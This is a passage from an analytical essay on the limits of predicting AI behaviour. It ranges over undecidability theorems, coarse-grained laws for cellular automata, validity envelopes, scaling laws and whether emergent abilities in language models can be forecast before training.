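| 6 words | 10^30 | about 32 billion years |
| 100 words | 10^500 | about 3 × 10^480 years |

If the testers had started at the Big Bang, about 14 billion years ago, they would still not have finished the six-word prompts. Leaving out the gibberish would not help enough. Even if only ten words made sense at each position, there would be 10^100 prompts of 100 words, and running them would take about 3 × 10^80 years. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random would also need more than one run per prompt.

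There are too many possible prompts to check one at a time, but that doesn't rule out reasoning about many of them together. A short argument about the pieces left on the board covers all of the R pentomino's infinitely many later steps. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar method for simple neural networks. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula throughout each, so an engineer could check a whole region at once. However, the number of regions can be enormous, and the transformers behind chatbots don't divide their inputs so neatly.

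### Undecidability

Several authors look for a firmer limit on prediction in the theory of computation. They start from the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed no general method can solve: determining, for any given program, whether it will ever stop. This result also limits prediction in the Game of Life.

Melo and colleagues adapt his proof to AI. Suppose a program, the verifier, can correctly report whether all the outputs of any other program are acceptable. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, produces an unacceptable output if the verifier approves it, and produces only acceptable outputs otherwise. The verifier is wrong either way, so no verifier can be right about every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

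The proof rules out a verifier that works for arbitrary programs, including those written to defeat it. "The keyword here is arbitrary", Melo and colleagues write. Engineers releasing a chatbot have to judge only one network, which passes each input through a fixed number of layers and then stops. If its input is at most L bits long, they could in principle check all of the roughly 2^L possible inputs. The question is therefore decidable, although for a large model the checking would take far too long.

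A model may no longer be guaranteed to stop once engineers turn it into an agent by feeding its outputs back in until it signals that its task is finished. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee by limiting the number of rounds. More generally, they recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of verifying an arbitrary program afterwards. One design passes every output through a judge, a second program that replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. The combined system is then safe by construction, provided somebody can write the judge. This is easy when the requirement is that a number lie between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write a judge that recognises all harmful medical advice.

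Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, agrees that a fixed finite system is decidable, though the computation may be impractical, but he thinks this exception is too small to matter. He argues that a highly general AI system might rewrite itself, so a useful guarantee would have to cover whatever finite system it became next. He uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no mechanical method can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures. He also uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next change.

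His theorems still concern methods that must work in every case. A company that updates its model can examine the new version. This is as hard as examining the old one, but the update adds no further undecidability. Designers can also restrict what a system may change, for instance by preventing it from modifying the output judge. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes such restrictions as sacrificing generality, but an engineer responsible for the system's safety may gladly accept that.

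A third argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of digits. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will do. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes a single use of an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the safety policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the complexity of x. He proves that, for any sound formal system of proof and any large enough number n, no string x exists for which the system can prove

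P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is by contradiction. If the system could prove such a statement, a program could search through all the system's proofs, stop at the first one of this form and print x. That program consists of fixed instructions plus the number n, which takes few digits to write (a billion takes about 30 binary digits). So for large n, a program much shorter than n would print x, even though the system had proved that no program that short can.

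Hasan's theorem does not support his conclusion that no formal verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. The theorem concerns proving both that x complies and that x is complex, and the difficulty comes from proving complexity. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that formal systems cannot prove high complexity beyond some limit. A safety verifier needs to prove only P(x), that x complies. Suppose a policy requires the last digit of x to be 0. Half of all binary strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and a verifier can certify every one by checking the last digit, however complex the rest may be. Real safety policies are much harder to check, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

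### No proof that large models are irreducible

The theorems about arbitrary programs leave open whether any particular trained model is irreducible, and nobody has proved that one is. Wolfram writes only that training uses "what we can expect to be" irreducible processes. A proof would have to show that no method, known or unknown, is much faster than running the model. This is hard even for simple tasks. Wolfram noted in 2002 that decades of work had produced almost no firm lower limits on the difficulty of computations, and that new algorithms had several times proved far faster than anyone thought possible. Little had changed by 2026, when his *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* obtained limits by examining every possible machine up to a given small size, which hold only for machines no larger than that.

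Bedau has no proof that even the R pentomino is weakly emergent, but he disagrees "strenuously" with the complaint that a concept is of little use if people can rarely prove that it applies. He argues that claims of weak emergence, like many scientific claims, can have strong empirical support without a proof. He adds in a footnote that whether a shortcut exists is a mathematical fact, so it must be provable one way or the other unless it is undecidable. The proof might still be too hard for any human to find.

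His reply seems right, but the evidence for it is stronger for some systems than for others. Failing to find a shortcut is evidence that none exists only to the extent that people have looked hard in the right places. Enthusiasts have studied the Game of Life since 1970, and its single rule has never changed, whereas large language models are only a few years old and developers keep replacing them. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), there is "not yet" a systematic mathematical theory that predicts which forms of reasoning will appear in a network of a given size. One would expect such a theory to be missing if the models were irreducible, but also if the science were young.

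The claim may also be true of some behaviours and false of others. Bedau defines weak emergence for one macrostate of one system at a time, so researchers may be able to forecast a model's average error with a scaling law even if they can find its answers to particular questions only by running it. Someone who says that a model is irreducible therefore needs to say which behaviour they mean. An engineer who has no shortcut for predicting that behaviour must run the model, even if an undiscovered shortcut exists.

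## The view that safety needs laws of behaviour rather than a derivation from the rules

Boiler makers can keep a boiler from bursting by relying on laws that relate the steam's pressure, temperature and volume, without tracking individual molecules. Some researchers think AI safety could work in a similar way. If a model's large-scale behaviour obeys stable laws, engineers could use those laws to judge whether it is safe, without deriving its behaviour from its training rules or weights.

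*Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, where each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet anyone can predict that squeezing the air into half the volume at the same temperature will roughly double its pressure. McKenzie (2025) points out in *Emergence* that physicists understood thermodynamics before they understood atoms. A law can therefore be useful before anyone has derived it.

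### A law about gliders

Bedau gives an example of such a law in the Game of Life. He asks whether living cells scattered at random over a board will, within a hundred steps, produce a glider that lasts at least twelve steps. The answer is obvious for a few boards, since an empty board never produces a glider and neither does one with only well-separated two-by-two squares. For most boards, nobody can tell without running the game. Bedau shows one random board that has a glider by step 26 and another that has none by step 115.

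But someone who runs enough random boards can count how often a glider appears and write the result as a law:

prob(X is G) = k

Here X is a random board, G is the property of quickly producing a glider, and k is the measured frequency. Bedau gives no value for k but reports that most random boards have G. He thinks observation is generally the only way to discover laws like this.

The law is enough to bet on the next hundred boards, as long as people keep filling them in the same way. If only one cell in a hundred starts alive, more than 99% of the living cells die at the first step for lack of neighbours, and a board of a few thousand cells will rarely produce a glider. The law is therefore incomplete unless it states the size of the board and the share of cells that start alive.

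Some laws can predict the effect of a disturbance as well as record a frequency. Bedau's other example is a simulation by Norman Packard in which simple creatures look for food, reproduce and pass on genes that control how they react to their surroundings. One extra gene sets how often the others mutate. Bedau and his colleagues suspected that evolution would balance the need to keep useful genes against the need to try new ones, and the mutation rate did tend to settle between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They then scrambled the behavioural genes of every creature partway through a run. The mutation rate should have risen, because the population suddenly needed new genes more than old ones. It did rise, then fell again as the population recovered. The law had predicted this correctly, though nobody had derived it from the simulation's rules.

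### From a complicated rule to a simple one

Researchers can also look for a law by starting with a system's rule and searching for a simpler one that still works when they ignore most of the detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried this with cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and, more fully, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They argue that computational irreducibility makes a system unpredictable only for someone who wants every detail. They call a system predictable if it is reducible or has a coarse-grained version that is.

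They worked mainly with the 256 simplest automata. Each is a row of black and white cells, in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. One of them, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a cell is black at the next step if it and its two neighbours read 001, 100 or 111, and white otherwise.

To coarse-grain rule 146, one divides the row into blocks of three cells and replaces each block with a single coarse cell, which is black if all three cells are black and white otherwise. One then looks for a new rule for the coarse row such that running rule 146 for three steps and then coarse-graining gives the same result as coarse-graining first and applying the new rule once. If any starting row violates this condition, the attempt fails, and one has to try another block size or another way of colouring the coarse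 cells.

The new rule is rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. If three neighbouring cells are black, checking the cases shows that the five cells in the row before that determine their colours must all have been black. (If the first three of those five had been 001, for example, cells two to four would have started with 01, and no pattern starting with 01 produces a black cell.) By the same reasoning, seven cells were black one step earlier, and nine the step before that. Conversely, nine black cells in a row always leave the middle three black after three steps. So a block ends up black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks started black.

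The table shows an example in which all the cells beyond the edges start white.

| Step | Rule 146, in blocks of three | Coarse row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 111 111 001 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 100 011 111 111 111 110 110 | |
| 2 | 010 101 111 111 111 100 000 | |
| 3 | 000 000 111 111 111 010 000 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |

Rule 128 is easy to predict because a run of black cells loses one cell from each end at every step. A run of 1,001 black coarse cells disappears after 501 coarse steps, or 1,503 steps of rule 146, and nobody has to work through the steps in between to predict this.

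The coarse version loses nearly everything that makes rule 146 look complicated. It shows the blocks 010, 110 and 000 as the same white cell, although they can lead to very different patterns later. Israeli and Goldenfeld call such details relevant because they affect the original system's future. Swapping one of these blocks for another can change the pattern over an ever wider area and still leave every later coarse row the same. Details are irrelevant if their effects die out. Discarding only irrelevant details is safer, but it cannot turn a complicated rule into a simple one. With blocks of six cells, it reduces the 64 possible blocks of rule 146 only to 62.

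Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 automata. They don't know whether their attempts on the other 16 failed for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so it isn't a confirmed case of an irreducible system with a predictable large-scale version. The only confirmed case among the 256 is rule 110, which can carry out any computation, but the result for it is much weaker. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so if a coarse cell is black only for that sequence, the whole coarse row turns white at the first step and stays white. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this trivial, so *Prediction* overstates the result when it describes rule 110 as "relatively simple and predictable" at the coarse level.

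They found a better example in a 14-colour automaton by Albert and Culik, which can simulate any other automaton. Its design leaves some entries of the rule open, and these can be chosen so that one coarse version has four colours and never changes. This version correctly represents three kinds of lasting structure but omits everything more complicated.

Wolfram didn't know whether the predictable parts of a system would be the parts people care about, but sometimes they are. Rule 184, for example, is a toy model of a one-lane road on which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Grouping the spaces in pairs and colouring each pair by the number of cars in it gives a coarse version of the model. Its three colours roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams, and a simple rule predicts how the jams develop.

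### Applying the idea to AI

Israeli and Goldenfeld limit their optimism to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. Language models are different, because training adjusts each weight separately. Krakauer and colleagues, who draw on their work, think this makes claims of emergence harder to establish in language models than in gases. A language model could still have simple large-scale variables that help predict its behaviour, much as interest rates and unemployment let economists forecast recessions, imperfectly, without following every worker. But researchers have to show that the model has such variables.

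Krakauer and colleagues doubt that sudden jumps in test scores are enough to show emergence in a language model. Water freezes as a single quantity, its temperature, falls, whereas a language model's "scale" combines a huge body of text with billions of interdependent weights. Some of the jumps also become gradual when researchers score the answers differently. And a computer program may do nothing useful until somebody writes its last loop, then suddenly work without having become any easier to describe.

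People who hold this view want evidence from inside the network that a few simpler variables control its behaviour. One possible example is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and seemed to form an internal representation of the board. But a later study suggested that this representation was really a large collection of rules of thumb.

An engineer could use a law that links a model's failures to features of its inputs, even if nothing inside the network were simple. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), propose a research programme to find such laws. They want to predict whether a system's result will be valid, meaning correct, safe or acceptable by some other measure, rather than the result itself. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car needs to know whether it will arrive safely, but not when it will brake.

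They imagine six self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One car's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on fog. For two of the cars, no simple pattern separates the successes from the failures. A passenger could use the first car fairly safely by keeping to straight roads, even though its average is the same as the others'.

Their formal definition measures unpredictability, Q:

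Q = min over p̂ in F_b of the average of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

The average is over the combinations of task i, system s and user u that occur in practice. The predictor p̂ takes i, s and u as input and outputs a probability for each possible value of V, the validity of the result; v is the value that occurs. S is a penalty for bad forecasts, for example the squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). F_b is the set of predictors that people can build and run within a budget b. Q is therefore the average penalty of the best predictor in F_b.

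Suppose a car always succeeds on straight roads and always fails on winding ones, and makes half its journeys on each. Someone who knows only the average will forecast 0.5 every time and receive a penalty of 0.25, but someone who looks at the map will receive no penalty, so Q is zero. If the car instead failed at random on half its journeys, nobody could get a penalty below 0.25. A car that crashed on every journey would also have a Q of zero, which is why Zhou and colleagues want high validity as well as low unpredictability.

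With unlimited resources, people could predict a deterministic system by simulating it and its surroundings. A small budget rules this out, so Q measures how well people can predict validity by a shortcut. This resembles the proposal to treat weak emergence as a matter of degree, except that Q concerns only the validity of the result.

Some predictors of this kind already work fairly well. Zhou and colleagues describe ADeLe, a project that rated test questions on 18 scales according to the abilities they demand, such as quantitative reasoning. A predictor then learned from the past results of 15 language models. Given one question that a model gets right and one that it gets wrong, the predictor ranked them correctly about 84% of the time on familiar kinds of task and 81% on unfamiliar ones. A predictor that instead used a numerical summary of the questions' wording fell from about 80% to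 74%. The law based on abilities therefore carried over to new tasks better than the one based on wording.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, also argues for studying models at a higher level, but by looking inside the network. Hendrycks and Hiscott oppose relying on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by the computations its weights carry out. They doubt that a paragraph could capture what a leading model does, since its weights fill terabytes. If a paragraph could, they think engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job.

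That argument works against a short explanation of everything a model does, but not against one of a single behaviour. The gas laws are short and describe how a gas behaves, even though nobody could use them to reconstruct the path of a molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott seem to accept this in practice, because they recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to traits such as honesty. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a pattern to change how the model behaves.

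They compare this approach to meteorology, in which nobody tracks every molecule of the atmosphere. But forecasters still simulate the atmosphere step by step, only in less detail. A coarse description of a model might likewise need much less computation than the model and still have to be run step by step to reach an answer.

### The rare harmful case

The main problem with this view is that a law can hold in almost every case and fail in the ones that matter most for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott raise a version of this problem against mechanistic interpretability, arguing that compressing a model into a short explanation loses its unusual cases, where the risks often lie. But their own approach also compresses the model, so the objection applies to it too.

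In the rule 146 example, the sixth block ends as 010, which appears as white in the coarse row. If an isolated black cell stood for a harmful answer, the coarse law's prediction would have been correct but given no warning of the harm. A different colouring of the coarse cells could pick out isolated black cells, but then there might be no simple rule for updating the coarse row. As Israeli and Goldenfeld note, people can choose only among the coarse descriptions that the system allows.

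Thermodynamics largely avoids this problem because an engineer rarely cares about one molecule. Differences between molecules cancel out, leaving a variation of roughly one part in a trillion in a container of 10^24 molecules, so a single odd molecule cannot burst a boiler. The harm from a chatbot's answers does not cancel out in this way, because one answer can help somebody make a weapon even if a million others are good.

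The formula for Q has the same weakness when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in a million conversations. A predictor that forecasts success every time misses every dangerous answer, yet its average penalty is only 0.000001. By this measure the chatbot is almost perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues recognise that extrapolating an average is not enough for rare events, and their definition of validity lets people give serious harms extra weight. Even with that weighting, a predictor that learns from past results would need enough examples of failures to recognise the next one.

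A law of behaviour can also fail when conditions change. The law about gliders fails if people start filling the boards more thinly, and developers cannot control what users type as closely as Bedau could control his boards. Some users deliberately look for prompts that make a chatbot misbehave, a problem that doesn't arise with the molecules in a boiler.

### Stating and enforcing limits

Defenders of the view can reply that other engineers handle the same problem by setting operating limits. A boiler maker states a maximum pressure and fits a valve that opens before the steam reaches it. The maker doesn't need to know how the boiler would behave at ten times that pressure, because the valve is there to stop the pressure from getting that high.

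Zhou and colleagues define a similar limit for AI systems, which they call a validity envelope. It is the largest part of a system's range of use in which average validity is at least some level ω and the average penalty for predicting it is at most σ. The operator then refuses tasks outside the envelope, which for a self-driving car could include a trip on a winding road in fog.

They give figures from an earlier test of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on tidying up data. A small predictor estimated the chance of success before each task, and the researchers rejected any task with a chance below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Without the predictor, the model would have got 552 of every 1,000 tasks right and 448 wrong. With it, about 544 right answers and 242 wrong ones would remain, raising accuracy from 55% to 69%. This is a large gain for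 a check that takes little computing, but nearly a third of the remaining answers were still wrong. A stricter threshold would remove more of the wrong answers, but also more of the correct ones.

Users' own judgement is a poor substitute for such a check. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which ordinary people forecast whether an AI system would succeed. Their average penalty was about 0.25, the same as for answering "50%" every time, compared with 0.15 for a well-calibrated predictor. People assumed that the same questions would be hard for the system as for a person, so one mistake on an easy question made them trust it too little.

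The reply works best when someone can measure the conditions that matter. A gauge shows the pressure in a boiler, and a car's sensors can detect fog. Nobody has a comparably direct way to measure whether a question to a chatbot is too unlike the cases its safety record is based on. A predictor can estimate this, but it is usually a trained model too, so it can also fail on unfamiliar cases.

Developers can make the problem easier by restricting what a system does. A program that only sorts customers' complaints into five departments has few ways to cause serious harm, and its operator can send doubtful cases to a person. People value a general-purpose chatbot largely because it accepts almost any request, so strict limits would make it much less useful. Zhou and colleagues would accept some loss of usefulness to make a system more predictable. In a contest for AI agents on navigation tasks,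 the entry Sparklemotion succeeded more often than another, Juohmaru, but its failures were much harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru might be the better choice.

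## Whether behaviour can be predicted before training is finished

Operators can set limits for an AI system once they have a record of its successes and failures, but a developer who is still planning a model has no such record. Training the model would supply one, but it could also create the danger the developer hoped to avoid. The developer can instead try to forecast the model's behaviour from smaller models or from the early part of its own training run. Researchers can forecast a large model's average error well this way, but they have had much less success forecasting particular abilities, which matter more for safety.

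### Scaling laws

The average error is the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. For each piece of a word in a test text, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that piece coming next, and drop the minus sign. The loss is the average of these results. A loss of 2.82 means that the model typically gave the right piece a probability of about 6%, and a loss of 1.98 means about 14%.

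According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), interest in scaling laws grew after Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. One of the most widely used forms is the additive Chinchilla law, which gives the loss L and takes its name from a language model of 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of word pieces in the training text. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from past runs. Two of the terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. The third, E, is the part of the loss that remains, because nobody can always tell which word comes next.

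Suppose E is 1.7, A and B are both 400, and α and β are both 0.3. Since 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2, ten times as many weights will halve the size term, and ten times as much text will halve the data term.

| Weights | Word pieces | E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.70 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 2.82 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.70 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 2.26 |
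| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1.98 |

Each row takes about a hundred times as much computation as the one above it, so a developer would like to fill in the last row without training that model. Researchers train many small models with different values of N and D, then find the constants that make the formula best match the final losses. They check the formula against larger models left out of the fit. One collection of runs in *Skaling* (2026) covers 404 combinations of model size and amount of text, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion weights. The training settings have to be nearly ideal for every combination, or the formula will partly reflect poorly chosen settings.

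With the right formula, the losses of large models can be predicted very accurately from those of smaller ones. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), formulas fitted to 221 training runs of models with at most 4 billion weights predicted the losses of 23 larger models with an average error of 0.8% or 1.3%, depending on the formula. In another test in the same paper, a formula without the constant E predicted a loss that was 0.5 too low for a model with 12 billion weights.

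Those larger models already existed when the researchers fitted their formulas. *Predict before you train* (2026), a particle physics study, used a stricter order, fitting a law to small models before training five larger ones with up to 113 times as much computation as any run in the fit. All five losses were within 1% of the prediction, and the average error was 0.26%. The reduction in computation was much smaller than 113-fold, because the fit used several runs for each of 136 combinations of model size and computation.

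Other attempts have been less accurate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a law fitted to models of 14 and 30 million weights and tested on models of up to 600 million, with a typical error of about 8%. In the illustration above, 8% of 2.26 is 0.18, nearly two thirds of the improvement from the next hundredfold increase in computation. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey that found that published laws were hard to reproduce and that those fitted to small models were unreliable. Its own results are more encouraging, provided that researchers tune every small model carefully and don't extrapolate too far.

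Biderman and colleagues point out that AI companies already rely on these forecasts to plan expensive training runs and to notice early when one is going wrong. This is a success for the view that researchers can find laws of behaviour without deriving them from the training rules. Someone who can predict a model's loss to within 1% before training has found a shortcut, so at that level of accuracy the loss is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

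A forecast of a model's loss is little help in predicting any one ability, because the loss is an average over all the test text. Instructions for making a nerve agent would take up a tiny fraction of an ordinary collection of writing, so learning to write them could change the model's loss by far less than the error in the forecast.

Loss is correlated with average performance on tests. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that models' mean accuracy on five language tests followed a single curve when plotted against loss, even when the models were trained on repeated or paraphrased text. But the curve may not hold for a different kind of training data. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

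### Abilities that seem to jump

GPT-3's sudden success at three-digit addition is one of many similar cases. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities for which small models score near chance and models above some threshold do much better. It concludes that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the small models' scores, which show no trend.

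The threshold depends on the model as well as the task. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's score rose well above zero at 13 billion weights, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues add that better training data could lower the threshold for a given ability.

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause, and proposed a different design. Google then trained PaLM without the proposed changes, using about eight times as much computation, and it did comfortably better than guessing. The GPT-3 team had misjudged what the missing ability would require, even though they had complete access to their model.

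Wei and colleagues also point out that nobody trains a language model specifically for most of these tasks, and they think we probably don't know the full range of tasks that existing models can do. Better curve-fitting cannot solve this problem, because a forecast has to be about an ability that someone has thought to name.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way answers are scored. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that 25 of the 29 scoring methods the researchers examined showed no sudden jumps. The other four were strict methods such as exact match, which gives an answer with one wrong digit the same score as nonsense.

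Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets the whole answer right is p^10.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 |

The left column rises in even steps, while the right column stays near zero and then climbs sharply. On a test of 100 sums, a model in the top row would get none right about nine times out of ten, so a researcher would probably conclude that it couldn't add. A larger test would show that it sometimes succeeds. Anyone who had measured the accuracy per digit in small models could have extended that trend and calculated the right column in advance.

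Schaeffer's team also produced sudden jumps on purpose by using harsh scoring methods on models that process images. Nobody had previously reported emergent abilities in such models. Schaeffer concluded of human-level AI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

Berti and colleagues think he claimed too much. His team's gentler score for arithmetic counts how many symbols must be changed to correct an answer. If a model gives 4237 + 5487 as 2724 instead of 9724, the answer needs only one change, although it is wrong by 7,000. They also object to the team's definition of a jump. By their account, the difference between the best and worst scores had to be more than 100 times the typical difference between one model size and the next. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would rate only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

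All-or-nothing scoring is also right for some purposes. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters to policymakers may have no version that gives partial credit. A program for breaking into a bank's computers either works or doesn't, and a bank gains little from learning that a model got 90% of the lines right.

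### Jumps that survive a gentler score

Later studies found jumps that do not depend on harsh scoring. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Du and colleagues, who trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them on multiple-choice questions throughout training. They measured the probability that each model gave to the correct choice, rather than counting right answers. Performance still stayed flat, then rose abruptly once the loss fell below a certain value, whatever the size of the model. Snell and colleagues saw the same pattern on two tests of this kind.

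Gu and colleagues found a jump in the loss itself. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how well models learned the biographical facts. A model learned almost none of these facts when the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, even after training on each fact thousands of times, but learned them readily above that share.

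Sun and Wang, however, analysed the scores of 1,186 models on six tests and of 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found only gradual curves. But pooling thousands of models from different developers could hide jumps. If one family of models learns arithmetic at 13 billion weights and another at 68 billion, the average over both will rise in two smaller steps, and the average over fifty families may look smooth.

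On balance, harsh scoring explains many of the jumps but not all of them, and researchers usually found that explanation only after the jump. A researcher who has seen both the small models and the large ones can look for a score that rises smoothly between them. To forecast the next ability, the researcher would have to choose the score before seeing the large model. Accuracy per digit is an obvious choice for addition, but it is much harder to know what to measure in a small model to find out whether a larger one will be able to deceive its users.

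Some developers base their safety plans on a weaker form of smoothness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach, which assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI systems' general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. This would let the company test its safety methods on each generation and correct them before the next. The assumption concerns capability as a whole, so it could be true even if a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, arrived suddenly. General continuity would give little protection in that case.

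### Forecasting an ability that small models lack

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would appear using only models that did not yet have it. Their method uses fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They noticed that fine-tuned models start to do better than guessing earlier than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and that fine-tuning on more examples makes the improvement start even earlier.

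They describe the score on a task by

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. (A and E have different meanings here from those in the scaling law.) If A is 100, B is 25 and E is 1.9, a model with a loss of 2.0 scores 25% and one with a loss of 1.8 scores 35%. Fine-tuning on D examples raises E, so that models with a higher loss can already do the task. Snell and colleagues fitted this relation with

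E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They then calculated E for the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The result is a forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

The team fitted the formula to saved copies of a model with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true value on each of four tests, which covered school mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and grammar. When the team left out the later copies of the small model, the forecasts for general knowledge and mathematics still worked with about a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear, while those for common sense and grammar needed about half.

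This was progress on a problem for which no method had existed, but the forecasts do not reach far ahead. PaLM used eight times as much computation as GPT-3, so even a method that could forecast results at four times the computation would not have been enough to predict PaLM's success at Word in Context from GPT-3. The margin of error is also wider than it sounds, because with the illustrative constants used earlier, a model with a loss of 2.26 would need nearly four times as much computation to lower its loss by 0.1. Many of the team's forecasts, however, had much smaller errors than that.

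Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion weights, solved almost none of the problems in a difficult programming test. The researchers predicted that a larger model trained on the same data would start to solve them at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They note that OpenAI had forecast abilities from models with a thousandth of the computation, but only abilities that the small models already showed to some degree.

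A newer method seems to forecast that far ahead for abilities that small models lack. Researchers at Stanford give the models hints, which turn a test into a series of easier versions on which even a weak model gets some questions right. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) used models trained with at most 10^20 arithmetic operations to forecast how a model trained with 10^23 would score on a test of school mathematics. The large model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of that. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations hardly improved it. Over three tests and several families of models, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

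Hints can avoid the problem of hindsight, because researchers can use them to build easier versions of a test before anyone trains the large model. Researchers still have to choose which ability to test and find a test with known answers, and both are easier for mathematics than for deception.

A developer can also make the forecast after training has begun. The method in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a model's test scores from the first fifth of a run to forecast its scores for the rest. It did better than standard formulas on runs with new random seeds, new training data and new kinds of model, even though the researchers gave those formulas the true future loss. The developer will already have paid for part of the run by then, but could still stop it if they forecast a dangerous ability.

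### How much depends on chance

All these methods assume that two runs with the same training rules will turn out much alike. Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested this in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, using networks that sort small pictures into ten categories. They trained a network, then trained it again with one starting weight changed by the smallest amount the computer could store.

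After three passes through the training pictures, one network was 41% accurate and the other 31%. By the end of training, they had reached 90.1% and 90.0%. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment a hundred times, changing a different weight each time, the final accuracy typically varied by only about 0.2 percentage points. Yet any two networks disagreed on about 11% of the pictures. On a harder set of pictures, they disagreed on about 21%, although their overall accuracy varied even less.

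Havlík compares this sensitivity to the butterfly effect in weather, and thinks it is practically impossible to predict when a network will acquire an ability. The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. The weights and individual answers are as unpredictable as the weather on a given day, but the average accuracy is more predictable, as the climate is. Whether an ability can be predicted therefore depends on whether it behaves more like the average accuracy or like the weights and individual answers.

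Language models also behave consistently in some ways and vary by chance in others. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes between 14 and 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, and models of all sizes began to give better-than-random answers at about the same point in training. The only two outliers were runs at the largest size in which the loss suddenly spiked during training. But models that differed only in their seed agreed only moderately on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

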